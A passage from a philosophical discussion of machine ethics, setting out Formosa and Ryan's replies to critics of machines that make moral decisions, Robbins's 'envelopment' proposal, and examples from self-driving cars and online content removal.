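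Critics of Formosa and Ryan also doubt that designers know which uses of a machine are wrong. A car that won't start when the driver has been drinking seems like a good idea, but it would stop a woman who has had a few drinks from driving away from a violent partner. Formosa and Ryan reply that this is a reason to build a car that can take her situation into account. The same reasoning favours a language model over a keyword filter, which will delete a comedian's advert for containing a slur, whatever the reason for posting it.

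The critics also worry that people will lose their moral skills if they hand moral decisions to machines. Formosa and Ryan accept this as a reason for caution, but they think it would be perverse to refuse to build better decision-makers just so that people could go on making worse decisions. They add that people would still exercise moral judgment in their relationships and in deciding how to live.

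Formosa and Ryan don't claim that an explicit ethical agent would have moral autonomy in the sense premise 2 requires. They set aside questions of consciousness and free will. They therefore mainly challenge premise 2, since they would let some machines make moral decisions without first settling whether the machines are full moral agents.

Robbins instead proposes "envelopment", which means restricting a machine to a setting where its designers know its training data, inputs, functions, outputs and limits. A dishwasher, for example, works inside a box, so it can't hit anyone. Formosa and Ryan object that self-driving cars would be much less useful if they had to stay in special zones without pedestrians or human drivers. Envelopment suits content removal better. A platform could limit software to removing spam and copies of known abuse images, and send everything else to people. But as with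 Meta's plan, something first has to recognise the comedian's advert and the air-strike footage as hard cases, and software would need some moral competence to do this.
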